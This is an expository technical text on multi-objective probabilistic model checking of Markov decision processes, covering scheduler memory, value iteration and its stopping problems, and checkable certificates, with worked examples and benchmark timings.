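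Brázdil and colleagues apply the program to a two-state MDP, which can again represent a server. In s₁ the server can answer client 1 and stay there, or move to s₂. In s₂ it can only answer client 2, and it can never return to s₁. Each client must receive an expected average of at least 0.5 answers per step.

Since nothing leads back to s₁, the recurrent balance there gives *move* a frequency of 0. The two answering actions each need a frequency of at least 0.5 and the total is 1, so each has exactly 0.5. The third equation gives w(s₁) = w(s₂) = 0.5, and the transient balance at s₁ gives y(s₁, *move*) = 0.5. The scheduler therefore tosses a fair coin at the start and either answers client 1 for ever or moves to client 2. A memoryless scheduler can produce only the averages (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it cannot give both clients even 0.4. This example refuted an earlier claim that memoryless schedulers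 can come arbitrarily close to every vector on the Pareto curve.

In general, a scheduler needs only two memory locations, one for each phase, to meet any achievable demands on expected averages. The linear program has a solution exactly when such a scheduler exists, and both can be found in polynomial time.

A memoryless scheduler read off such a program can be far from optimal. In reach-avoid problems, a controller tries to reach a goal while keeping the probability of ever entering a forbidden set below a limit. If both sets are absorbing, the probability of reaching each one equals the expected long-run share of time spent in it. Ávila and Junca used this fact to obtain a linear program and constructed memoryless policies from it. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, arrive at the same program but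 show that memoryless policies can fall far short of its optimum.

Suppose that, in the three-state example, *try* reaches the goal with probability 0.09, enters the forbidden state with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing, while *wait* changes nothing. The probability of entering the forbidden state may be at most 0.09. A memoryless policy that gives *try* any positive probability eventually enters the forbidden state with probability 0.1, so the only memoryless policy allowed is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal. A policy that chooses at the start to try forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise to wait forever, reaches the goal with probability 0.81 and the forbidden state with probability 0.09. In other instances, the gap in goal probability between the best memoryless policy and the best policy overall comes arbitrarily close to 1.

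### Good averages in every run

The scheduler that tosses a coin between the two clients meets the demand on expected averages, but in every run it abandons one client. Adding an action *return* from s₂ to s₁ does not rule this out, since the same solution still satisfies the linear program. To give both clients good service in the same run, a designer has to bound the probability that a run has good averages.

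With *return* available, suppose the server changes clients with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise answers the current one. Each client receives an average of 0.495 answers per step in almost every run. Changing clients less often brings the averages closer to 0.5, but a finite-memory scheduler cannot reach 0.5 for both, because it either spends a fixed share of its time moving or eventually stops moving. A scheduler with unlimited memory can answer each client once in a row, then twice, then three times, and so on. The share of time spent moving tends to 0, and both averages tend to 0.5.

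Brázdil and colleagues show that, in general, a scheduler may need infinite memory to reach given averages with a given probability, but a memoryless randomised scheduler can come as close as desired to those averages with the same probability. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) gives algorithms that optimise expected averages while also guaranteeing a minimum average with a given probability. They run in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

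### Combining long-run constraints

A steady-state constraint bounds the share of time a system spends in certain states. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that combines such constraints with a temporal-logic requirement and long-run rewards. The tool forms the product of the model with an automaton and solves one linear program.

In one example, an agent moves around a grid of nine cells, two of which are on fire. It must fetch a watering can before it enters a burning cell and spend at least 25% of its time at home in the long run. The tool maximises the share of time spent fighting fires and returns 0.5. However, the policy it finds has two separate cycles, one through the burning cells and one through the home cell. A run that settles in the home cycle never fights a fire again. The tool has an option to search for policies whose recurrent behaviour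 stays within a single MEC.

On grids of 128 by 128 cells with random labels, a query that required visits to three kinds of cell and included steady-state constraints took 22 seconds on average. Maximising a long-run reward as well raised the average to 883 seconds.

Recurring requirements and steady-state constraints can together force a scheduler to use unlimited memory. If the server must answer client 2 infinitely often but spend 100% of its time on client 1, it has to visit client 2 ever more rarely. Bals and colleagues let the user set the average number of steps between visits, and the tool computes how far it must relax the other constraints. If the server visits client 2 once every 1,000 steps, for example, it can spend at most 99.9% of its time on client 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) addresses a related problem, in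 which a learning agent maximises a long-run average among the policies that meet a recurring requirement.

Some requirements must hold in every possible run, including runs of probability 0. Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, give an example in which a controller can toss a coin repeatedly until it succeeds but must not keep tossing for ever. An endless series of failures has probability 0 but is still a possible run, so the controller has to give up after some number N of tosses. It succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, which can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it. Yamauchi and Tei study games in which an opponent makes some of the choices. For finite-memory controllers and requirements given as Streett conditions, the negations of Rabin conditions, they prove that deciding whether a controller can guarantee a given probability is coNP-complete.

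Steady-state constraints also become harder with several agents. Linear programming solves the problem for a single agent in polynomial time, but Jonáš, Kučera and colleagues (2025) prove in *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents* that it is NP-hard for two agents, even without random transitions in the model. Suppose two technicians look after two machines, and a visit counts only once if both are at the same machine. If they start at different machines and swap places at every step, both machines always have a technician. But if each technician can also stay at the first machine for another step, and every available move must have positive probability, they will sometimes end up at the same machine and move together, however small the probability of staying. The second machine then has a technician at most 75% of the time.

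## Network protocols with thousands of states: trade-off curves by value iteration

Models of network protocols have many states because each state records what every device is doing and which messages are in transit. Zeroconf, a standard benchmark, lets a device join a local network without a central server to assign addresses. The device picks an address at random and sends a few probes to check whether another device already uses it. If it receives no objection, it keeps the address. Messages can get lost, so two devices may end up with the same address. The model gives fixed probabilities to the random choices and the losses, and the scheduler determines the order in which the parts of the network act.

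Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, study a Zeroconf query that relates the reliability of one component to the probability of a system-wide error. The scheduler represents the worst case, so it maximizes the probability of an error while keeping the component as reliable as required. In one version of the model, the highest error probability falls from about 0.0002 to about 0.0001 as the required reliability rises from 99.97% to just below 100%.

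The other benchmarks include a consensus protocol, in which processes use random choices to agree on a value, and a team-formation protocol, which should complete two tasks with high probability and form large teams. In another, a task scheduler must keep both expected completion time and expected energy use low.

### A curve from single-objective problems

The visit-count program needs a variable for every state-action pair. Forejt and colleagues avoid solving such a large program by using the observation that a routine for maximising weighted sums is enough. To decide whether some scheduler meets a demand r, their algorithm repeats four steps:

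1. Choose non-negative weights that sum to 1 and give r a higher score than every vector found so far. In the first round, any weights will do.
2. Find a scheduler with the highest weighted score, and compute its vector q.
3. If q scores less than r, answer no.
4. Otherwise add q to the list of vectors found. If some weighted average of the listed vectors is at least r in every entry, answer yes. If not, start another round.

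Each round gives an achievable vector and also a bounding line through it, beyond which no vector is achievable.

In the three-action model, the achievable set has the corners (0.6, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.8). Suppose the demand is (0.3, 0.6) and the first weights are (0.5, 0.5). Action a₃ has the highest score, 0.5, so the first vector is (0.5, 0.5). The demand scores 0.45, so the line doesn't rule it out. But the vector doesn't meet the demand, because it reaches only 0.5 on target 2 and the demand is 0.6.

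In the second round, the weights (0, 1) give the demand a score of 0.6 and the listed vector 0.5. The best scheduler for these weights chooses a₂ and adds (0, 0.8) to the list. Taking 0.6 of the first vector and 0.4 of the second gives (0.3, 0.62), which meets the demand, so the answer is yes. The algorithm also returns a scheduler that picks one of the two deterministic schedulers before the run, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and then follows it.

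The demand (0.4, 0.58) leads to the same first two rounds. No average of the two vectors meets it, so the algorithm runs a third round. It picks the weights (0.375, 0.625), which are the weights (0.6, 1) that ruled out this demand before, scaled to sum to 1. The demand again scores more than any scheduler, so no scheduler can meet it.

Many weights separate the demand from the vectors found so far, and the choice affects the number of rounds. Forejt and colleagues first put all the weight on one objective, a different one each time. They then solve a very small linear program to find the weights that give the demand the largest margin over the best vector found so far. The second and third rounds above use this rule.

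To draw the whole Pareto curve, the algorithm looks for gaps between the listed vectors and the bounding lines. In the example, weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) first give the vectors (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), and the bounds 0.6 for target 1 and 0.8 for target 2. These two bounding lines meet at (0.6, 0.8), far from the segment between the two vectors. The algorithm next uses weights (4/7, 3/7), which give both vectors the same score, and finds the corner (0.5, 0.5). It then runs two more rounds, one for each edge of the new curve, and finds nothing beyond it. The algorithm therefore finds the exact curve by solving five single-objective problems. For larger models, it can stop once every gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

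In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential, because each round may find only one of exponentially many faces of the curve.

### Value iteration inside each round

Forejt and colleagues solve the single-objective problems by value iteration, which stores an estimate x(s) of the best score attainable from each state s. All estimates start at 0. One update replaces them all by

x′(s) = maxₐ [ρ(s, a) + Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t)],

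where ρ(s, a) is the weighted reward for action a in state s. A target counts as a reward of 1, multiplied by its weight, on the first visit, so the updates run on the product MDP.

When the estimates have almost stopped changing, the program fixes the best action found for each state. It then runs similar updates without the maximum to compute the vector q, which contains the probability of each target under these actions.

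Value iteration also handles time limits. Each update moves one step further back from the end, so a reward that counts only during the first k steps is added only in the last k updates. A linear program would need a separate copy of the model for each value of a step counter. Forejt and colleagues took 0.36 seconds to compute the trade-off between energy use and queue length for a power manager over 300 steps.

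Their 2012 experiments ran on a computer with 8 GB of memory. The following times are for finding the best value of one objective under bounds on the others:

| Model | States | Linear programming | Value iteration | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, K = 4 | 5,449 | 1.25 s | 0.13 s | 2 |
| Zeroconf, K = 8 | 17,221 | 19.6 s | 0.76 s | 4 |
| Consensus, 3 processes | 61,017 | 144 s | 0.87 s | 3 |
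| Consensus, 3 processes | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.83 s | 3 |
| Team formation, 2 objectives | 907,993 | out of memory | 5.66 s | 2 |
| Task scheduler | 31,965 | 59 s | 6.10 s | 8 |
| Task scheduler | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,939 s | 8 |

The larger Zeroconf model has roughly three times as many states as the smaller one. Linear programming takes about 16 times as long on the larger model, and value iteration takes about 6 times as long. Value iteration solved models up to about 20 times as large as the largest that linear programming solved.

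With two objectives, even complete curves took at most 11 rounds. Curves for three objectives took more computation. For the largest team-formation model, the curve took 6 rounds and 13 seconds with two objectives, and 57 rounds and 142 seconds with three.

### Stopping too early

Value iteration usually approaches the true values without reaching them, so a program needs a rule for when to stop. A common rule is to stop once no estimate changes by more than some threshold. Forejt and colleagues used 10⁻⁶, the default in the model checker PRISM.

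A small change between updates does not imply a small error. Suppose that at each step a run reaches its goal with probability 10⁻⁷, fails permanently with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays in the same state. Success and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of success is 0.5. The first update raises the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷, a change below the threshold, so the program stops and returns 10⁻⁷. A rule based on the relative change would continue for about 900,000 updates and stop at 0.083, still far below 0.5.

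When the demands are lower bounds on probabilities, stopping early can make the program wrongly answer no. The estimates rise from 0 and never exceed the true values, so (apart from rounding errors) every vector on the list is achievable and a yes is correct. But an estimate that is too low also puts the bounding line too low, so in this example the program would reject a demand to reach the goal with probability 0.4. For upper bounds on expected costs, the program underestimates the costs and may accept a limit that no scheduler can meet.

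### Why upper bounds can get stuck

An upper bound on each value would show how far the estimates could still rise. Running the same updates, but starting with 1 in every state from which success might be possible, can give such bounds. The true value then lies between the two sequences. In the slow example, the upper sequence falls towards 0.5.

The patrol robot shows how this can fail. Its dock and patrol point form a loop, and the robot can leave only by attempting a delivery, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The highest probabilities of delivering from the two places satisfy

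x(dock) = x(patrol), x(patrol) = max(x(dock), 0.8).

The true value is 0.8 at both places, but any shared value between 0.8 and 1 also solves the equations. Starting from 0, the updates reach 0.8 at both places after two rounds. Starting from 1, they never change anything, because the dock and the patrol point each get the value 1 from the other. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) uses a similar pair of states to explain the problem.

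In general, the lower sequence converges to the smallest solution of the equations, and the upper sequence converges to the largest. The smallest solution is the true value. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) notes that the two solutions can differ only if the model has end components.

The MEC quotient removes the circular dependence. In the merged state *loop*, *deliver* has value 0.8 and *stay* has value 0, because a robot that patrols forever never delivers. The equation becomes

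x(loop) = max(0.8, 0),

which has only one solution. The upper bound falls from 1 to 0.8 in the first update.

The same repair works for every finite MDP. Let g(s) be the gap between the upper and the lower bound at s, and let a be the action that gives the highest upper bound in the next update. The new lower bound is at least as high as the one that a gives, so the new gap is at most

Σₜ P(s, a, t) · g(t).

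After n updates, the gap is therefore at most the highest probability, over all schedulers, that a run has not reached a final state within n steps. In the quotient, every scheduler reaches a final state with probability 1, so this bound tends to 0. The bound stays at 1 in the original model because the robot can patrol forever.

This method is called interval iteration. As *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains, a program can stop when the two bounds differ by less than 2ε in every state, because their midpoint is then within ε of the true value. Rounding can still make the bounds wrong unless the program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) gives a floating-point version with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

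### Faster bounds

Interval iteration can be slow. In the example with true value 0.5, each update multiplies the gap by 1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷, so guaranteeing an error below 10⁻⁶ takes about 66 million updates.

*Sound Value Iteration* speeds this up by tracking two numbers for each state, the probability of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability of still being undecided after k steps. In the example, these are 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷ after one step. An undecided run is back in the same state, so the true value x satisfies

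x = 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷)x,

which gives x = 0.5 immediately. In a larger model, undecided runs may be in different states, so the method uses the lowest and the highest value that any of these states could have.

Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, guess the upper bound. They run ordinary value iteration until it seems to have converged, raise the result slightly, and apply one more update to the raised values. If the update increases none of them, they are valid upper bounds, because the true values are the smallest values that an update does not increase. In the slow example, only guesses of at least 0.5 pass this test. The update raises a guess just above 10⁻⁷, so the program continues.

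The test also works inside an end component, which saves the time needed to transform the model beforehand. For the robot, a guess of 0.801 at both places stays at 0.801 after an update, so it is a valid upper bound even though the program has not merged the loop. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) guesses the value of a single state and checks whether the true value is above or below the guess, which at least halves the remaining interval each time.

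For very large models, a program can update only the states that simulated runs visit. Unvisited states keep the bounds 0 and 1, which matters little if runs rarely reach them. Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues (2018), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a protocol for which simple simulation works poorly. The protocol breaks down only after three failed messages in a row, and every success returns it to the start. If a message fails with probability 0.01, a simulated run needs about a million messages on average to reach the breakdown. Ashok and colleagues therefore build a search tree from the initial state and start new simulations at its leaves, where one or two messages have already failed. The program still has to merge end components, but only in the explored part of the model.

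### Is exact linear programming safer?

In theory, linear programming avoids the problem of deciding when to stop, because it finds an exact solution. It also takes polynomial time, whereas value iteration can take exponential time. An engineer verifying a safety-critical system might therefore choose linear programming, even if it is slower in practice, to be certain of the result.

That certainty depends on exact arithmetic, and most LP solvers use rounded, floating-point numbers. In *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) construct a simple family of MDPs for which all the floating-point LP solvers they tested give wrong results. Solvers that compute with exact fractions avoid these errors but need more time and memory.

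Ashok and colleagues give the usual explanation for why model checkers rarely use the polynomial-time methods, which is that practical models are so large that even polynomial algorithms are too slow, and heuristics that exploit the models' structure perform better. The measurements from 2012 support this for multi-objective queries, though they compare only one implementation of each approach. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues made a much broader comparison for single objectives, with two model checkers and ten LP solvers. They found no algorithm that was best on every model, but they recommend value iteration, particularly the optimistic version, as a sensible default.

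Some queries need an exact method. The demand (0.4, 0.56) in the three-action model lies exactly on the Pareto curve, and the patrol robot's demands also lie on their curve. If the lower and upper bounds always leave some gap, such a demand stays inside it, however small the gap becomes, so the bounds never settle whether the demand is achievable. A designer who can relax the demands slightly doesn't have this problem.

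The weighted-sum algorithm works with any method for single objectives, so exact results do not require one large linear program. Baier and colleagues use policy iteration with exact fractions in a tool based on the model checker Storm. Policy iteration starts with one action for each state, solves linear equations for the resulting values, and switches to better actions where they exist. It stops when no switch helps, which must happen because there are finitely many choices of actions. However, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues show that policy iteration loses its guarantee if the values at each stage are only accurate to within ε, so the equations need exact solutions.

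### Tools in 2025 and 2026

For multi-objective queries, PRISM can decide whether a demand is achievable, optimise one objective under bounds on the others, or approximate the Pareto curve. According to the PRISM manual page *Multi-objective properties*, the objectives can be temporal-logic properties. For example, a user can ask for the highest probability of staying in good states forever, subject to visiting another set of states infinitely often with probability at least 0.9.

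PRISM's default method for multi-objective queries is the weighted-sum algorithm with value iteration. Users can choose linear programming instead, but not for Pareto curves or time limits. PRISM doesn't support interval iteration for these queries, so a user who needs guaranteed bounds has to use another tool or check the answer separately.

Storm accounts for the approximation errors of each round in the final result, so it computes both lower and upper approximations of the achievable set. It also supports long-run averages and limits on accumulated costs. Baier and colleagues note that, unlike PRISM, it does not support multi-objective queries about general ω-regular properties.

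Sound algorithms can still be implemented incorrectly. In *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking* (2024), van Wijk found several mistakes in leading model checkers and corrected most of them. Reimplementing the most common algorithms in another collection of tools, the Modest Toolset, also revealed mistakes in the papers that introduced them. Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk followed this with *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026), which approximates the achievable set from below and above until the two converge.

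All these methods have to store the states they analyse. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) instead sample schedulers and estimate several objectives from simulated runs, so they can study models too large for exhaustive analysis. The estimates have statistical guarantees, so a sampled scheduler can show with high confidence that a demand is achievable, but a finite sample of schedulers cannot rule out a better one.

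## Checking the verifier's answer: certificates for protocol models

A designer who asks whether one scheduler can meet several constraints gets a yes or no from a complicated program, and such programs have bugs. Van Wijk found mistakes in leading model checkers in 2024, and Baier and colleagues cite a report of bugs from as early as 2008. If a model checker wrongly accepts a protocol, the designer may not find out until the protocol fails in use.

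If the verifier answers yes and also returns a scheduler, the designer can check the answer by solving the linear equations of the resulting Markov chain and comparing the probabilities with the constraints. A no is harder to check because it is a claim about infinitely many schedulers, so the designer has no single scheduler to test.

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each answer. For these queries, a certificate is a list of numbers that satisfy certain inequalities. A short, independent program can check the inequalities, regardless of how the verifier found the numbers.

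### Farkas' lemma

Suppose the patrol robot's designer raises the delivery demand from 0.4 to 0.5 and keeps the safety demand at 0.9. In the MEC quotient, the expected counts d of *deliver* and s of *stay* would have to satisfy

d + s ≤ 1, 0.8d ≥ 0.5, 0.8d + s ≥ 0.9.

Adding the second inequality to four times the third gives 4d + 4s ≥ 4.1. Multiplying the first by four gives 4d + 4s ≤ 4. No values of d and s satisfy both, so no scheduler meets the new demands.

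Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a contradiction always exists. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get a plainly false statement, such as 4.1 ≤ 4. In symbols, for any matrix A and vector b, exactly one of these is true:

- some vector x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax ≤ b;
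- some vector y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy ≥ 0 and bᵀy < 0.

The entries of y are the multipliers. The two statements cannot both be true, because x and y together would give 0 ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb < 0. One of them is always true, which is the harder part of the lemma. A verifier can therefore prove a yes with a solution of the linear program and a no with a list of multipliers.

### Counts for yes, weights and values for no

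Baier and colleagues presented both certificates in 2024. Assume that every target set Fᵢ consists of absorbing states and that a run can reach some absorbing state from every other state. Let P(s, a, Fᵢ) be the probability that action a leads from s into Fᵢ.

A certificate for a yes answer is any solution of the visit-count program for lower bounds. It consists of counts y(s, a) ≥ 0 such that each non-absorbing state's outflow minus its inflow is at most the probability of starting in that state, and the flow into each Fᵢ is at least rᵢ.

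A certificate for no consists of a weight wᵢ ≥ 0 for each demand and a value x(s) for each non-absorbing state, with

x(s) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) + Σᵢ wᵢ · P(s, a, Fᵢ) for each state s and action a,

x(s₀) < Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ,

where t ranges over the non-absorbing states and s₀ is the initial state.

The value x(s) is an upper bound on the expected weighted score that any scheduler can still collect from s. By the first inequality, x(s) is at least the expected score in the next step plus the expected value of x at the state that follows. Applying this n times shows that x(s₀) is at least the expected score in the first n steps plus the expected value of x at the state reached after them.

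The value left over is never negative. If the lowest value were negative, the inequality would force every possible next state to have the same value, and this cannot continue along a path that ends in an absorbing state. So no scheduler scores more than x(s₀). A scheduler that met all the demands would score at least Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ, which is higher than x(s₀), so no scheduler can meet them all.

For the robot, the certificate has weight 1 for delivery, weight 4 for safety and the value x(*loop*) = 4. These are the three multipliers from the contradiction above. A checker needs three calculations:

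- *deliver* scores 0.8 · (1 + 4) = 4, because a successful delivery counts towards both demands;
- *stay* scores 4, because an endless patrol counts towards safety only;
- the demands score 0.5 · 1 + 0.9 · 4 = 4.1.

Every scheduler divides its runs between *deliver* and *stay*, so every scheduler scores exactly 4 and none meets the demands.

With weight 1 for delivery, any safety weight w between 3 and 5 also works, because the demands then score more than either action. Equal weights fail because *deliver* scores 1.6 and the demands score only 1.4. If the designer asks for a delivery probability of 0.41, w must lie between 3.9 and 4.1. At 0.4, a scheduler can meet the demands, so no weights work.

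### Which certificates tolerate loops

Both certificates above remain valid in models with end components. When the demands are upper bounds, the certificates have the same form with the inequalities reversed, but they are valid only if the model has no end components apart from its absorbing states.

| Claim | Certificate | End components allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Some scheduler meets all lower bounds | counts | yes |
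| No scheduler meets all lower bounds | weights and values | yes |
| Some scheduler meets all upper bounds | counts, inequalities reversed | no |
| No scheduler meets all upper bounds | weights and values, inequalities reversed | no |

The original robot model shows what goes wrong in the last row. Suppose a verifier claims that no scheduler keeps the delivery probability below 0.5. This is false, because the robot can patrol for ever and never deliver. With weight 1 for delivery, the reversed inequalities are

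x(dock) ≤ x(patrol), x(patrol) ≤ x(dock), x(patrol) ≤ 0.8,

and x(dock) must be at least 0.5. The value 0.8 at both places satisfies all of them, so a checker would accept a false claim. The two places support each other's values although no delivery takes place.

In the quotient, the action *stay* adds the inequality x(*loop*) ≤ 0, and no false certificate remains. Baier and colleagues therefore first build the product MDP and the MEC quotient, then certify the answer there.

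For long-run averages, a certificate assigns each state two values, one for the average and one for temporary gains and losses. Suppose the designer of the server that can answer client 1 or move to client 2 for good demands expected averages of 0.6 and 0.5 answers per step. If each answer has weight 1, every step earns at most 1, so the long-run score is at most 1. The demands add up to 1.1, so they cannot both be met. In this certificate, both states have the value 1 for the average and 0 for temporary effects.

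### Certifying the maximal end components

The refutation for the robot is a proof about the quotient, so it applies to the robot only if the verifier merged the right states. The list of MECs therefore needs its own certificate.

The 2025 certificate from Baier and colleagues starts from a division of all states into groups. Each MEC should be one group, and each state outside the MECs should be a group by itself. Two distance labels show that each group is connected. In every group, one state is the centre, with both labels equal to 0. For every other state s in the group:

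- the forward label f(s) is positive, and some action that cannot leave the group can lead from s to a state with a smaller forward label;
- the backward label b(s) is positive, and some action that cannot leave the group can lead to s from a state with a smaller backward label.

Following decreasing forward labels leads from any state to the centre, and tracing decreasing backward labels shows that the centre can reach any state. A verifier can compute both labels with a breadth-first search, which visits states in order of their distance from the centre.

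The certificate also assigns each group a number, its rank, to prove that no group can be enlarged. Every action that can leave a group must have at least one possible next state in a group of lower rank. Suppose an end component contained states from several groups, and let G be one of these groups with the lowest rank. The end component must use an action that can leave G, or it could not reach the others. That action can lead to a state in a group of even lower rank, and since end components are closed, they must contain that state too. This contradicts the choice of G.

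For the robot, the groups are {dock, patrol point}, {*delivered*} and {*crashed*}. A valid certificate is:

| State | Forward label | Backward label | Rank of its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Patrol point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Delivered* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Crashed* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The action *back* justifies the patrol point's forward label, and *go* justifies its backward label. Only *deliver* can leave a group, and it leads from rank 1 to rank 0.

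The check fails for both kinds of mistake in a list of MECs. If the verifier misses the loop and puts the dock and the patrol point in separate groups, *go* requires the dock to have the higher rank and *back* requires the patrol point to have it, so no ranking works. If *back* can cause a crash and the verifier still reports the loop as a MEC, the patrol point has no valid forward label, because both of its actions can leave the group.

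The ranks can also reproduce a chain of deletions. In the version with a corridor, *cross* can lead from the corridor to *crashed*, so the corridor can have rank 1. *Detour* leads from the dock only to the corridor, so the loop then needs rank 2.

An earlier certificate proved the same property with expected rewards, which a verifier has to compute by linear programming or value iteration. Computing the ranks takes only another breadth-first search. The idea for the ranks comes from *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025). The whole certificate grows in proportion to the size of the model.

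### Proving that no suitable component exists

For recurring requirements, the quotient has actions of the form "stay and satisfy I", where I is a set of requirements. A verifier must also justify these actions, and the proof required depends on its answer.

For a yes answer, every such action must be genuine. The certificate contains an end component for each action, with its two labels, and the checker confirms that this component satisfies the requirements in I. The verifier may leave out genuine actions, because removing options cannot make an impossible demand achievable.

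If the verifier answers that the demands cannot all be met, its model may include actions that the protocol does not have, because demands that are impossible to meet with extra actions are also impossible to meet without them. But the verifier must prove that the model is not missing any real action. Baier and colleagues do this with absence certificates.

The earlier MEC {s₁, s₂} can satisfy either of two requirements but not both. To prove this, the verifier certifies the MECs that remain for each choice of Rabin pairs. With the pair for s₁, only s₂ remains, and a MEC certificate shows that no end component in this remainder contains s₁. No states remain with the pair for s₄.

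An absence certificate contains one MEC certificate for each choice of pairs, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. A better design probably can't avoid this growth altogether, because deciding whether a suitable end component exists is NP-complete. If short certificates of absence always existed, NP would equal coNP, and most researchers doubt that the two are equal.

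The verifier returns the product MDP, and the checker compares each state's transitions with the model and the automata, so the product needs no separate certificate.

### Showing the part of the model that matters

A certificate can show a designer that an answer is correct without explaining it. A list of 24,000 visit counts, for example, does not help much with debugging. Baier and colleagues therefore also compute witnessing subsystems, which are parts of the model that are enough to prove the claim.

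A subsystem keeps some of the states, including the initial one, and redirects every transition that leaves them to a dead state. A run that enters the dead state counts as failing every demand. Such a run may still succeed in the whole model, so a claim with lower bounds that holds in the subsystem also holds in the whole model. The argument fails for upper bounds, because states outside the subsystem can push a probability over its limit.

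The certificate shows which states to keep. For the robot with the corridor and the original demands of 0.4 and 0.9, the solution d = s = ½ gives *detour* and *cross* a count of 0, so we can cut out the corridor and the same counts still satisfy all the inequalities. In general, the states with positive counts form a witnessing subsystem for a yes answer. For a claim that every scheduler meets at least one of several lower bounds, the states with positive values form the witnessing subsystem.

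Finding the smallest subsystem means finding a certificate with as few positive entries as possible. This is a mixed-integer linear program, with a variable γ(s) for each state that must be 0 or 1. The program minimises the sum of these variables under the extra condition

y(s, a) ≤ M · γ(s),

where M is a large constant. If γ(s) is 0, the counts in s must be 0 as well.

In the quotient, each MEC is a single state, so the program keeps all of a MEC or none of it. For claims about every scheduler, keeping only part of a MEC would not help to prove the claim, because some scheduler could leave that part with probability 1 and end in the dead state. For claims that some scheduler exists, keeping only part of a MEC can give a smaller subsystem. Baier and colleagues give a larger program for this case but have not implemented it.

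### The 2024 experiments

Baier and colleagues tested their certificates with a Python prototype. It uses the model checker Storm to read models and build quotients, and the commercial solver Gurobi to solve the linear and mixed-integer programs. They ran it on a computer with a 3.6 GHz AMD Ryzen 5 3600 processor and 16 GB of memory, and limited Gurobi to five minutes per problem. The models included the consensus and Zeroconf protocols, the Firewire network protocol, a client-server protocol for mutual exclusion, the dining philosophers and a sensor network.

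The table gives mean times for claims that some scheduler meets all the demands. The last column gives the size of the smallest subsystem found, and the Firewire rows cover five sets of thresholds.

| Model | States | Building the program | Finding the counts | Building the scheduler | States in subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-server, 3 demands | 410 | 0.25 s | 0.02 s | 0.10 s | 93, after 5 s |
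| Client-server, 4 demands | 2,115 | 1.5 s | 0.03 s | 0.16 s | 93, after 71 s |
| Client-server, 5 demands | 10,610 | 13.8 s | 0.07 s | 0.55 s | 93, time-out |
| Firewire | 4,093 | 2.5 s | 0.04 s | 0.17 s | 89 to 577, time-outs |
| Firewire | 14,727 | 12.8 s | 0.08 s | 0.57 s | 89 to 577, time-outs |

Computing the certificate itself takes little time. For the larger Firewire model, solving the linear program took 0.08 seconds and turning the solution into a scheduler took 0.57 seconds. Building the program, including the product and the quotient, took more than ten times as long as both steps together. If a query is false, the verifier must solve a second linear program to get the weights and values, but the two programs take about the same time to solve. Storm decided most of the queries in under 0.1 seconds by value iteration, without producing a certificate, so the prototype was much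 slower overall.

Finding the smallest subsystem is the hard part. For Firewire, every search reached the time limit, and the program returned the best subsystem it had found. Some of these were still very small, with 89 of 14,727 states (0.6%). The subsystems also did not grow with the model. The client-server subsystem has 93 states whether the model has 410 states or 10,610, and the Firewire subsystems have the same range of sizes in both models. To understand why a large protocol meets its demands, a designer may therefore need to study only a part that already appears in a small version.

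Results were more mixed for claims about every scheduler. For Zeroconf with 12,881 states, the program found a subsystem of 29 states in about seven seconds. For the larger Firewire model, it finished three of five searches, and the subsystems ranged from 2.2% of the states to the whole model. For a dining-philosophers model with 956 states and constraints on long-run averages, the smallest subsystem was the whole model at all three thresholds tested, so it did not help explain the results.

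### Certificates from a faster algorithm

The 2024 prototype computes its certificates with linear programs, but the weighted-sum algorithm is usually faster at deciding queries. When the answer is no, that algorithm has already found the weights, and its last single-objective problem gives the values. For a yes answer, it produces only a list of schedulers and the probabilities for choosing among them, and in 2024 it was not obvious how to turn these into an easily checkable certificate.

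Baier and colleagues solved the problem in 2025 by computing each scheduler's visit counts and averaging them with those probabilities as weights. In the three-action model, the algorithm meets the demand (0.3, 0.6) by mixing a₃ and a₂ with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. These probabilities are also the visit counts, because each run uses exactly one action.

Their new tool, written in C++ on top of Storm, certifies queries about general ω-regular requirements. They ran it on an Intel i7-1165G7 processor with 32 GB of memory and limited each run to ten minutes.

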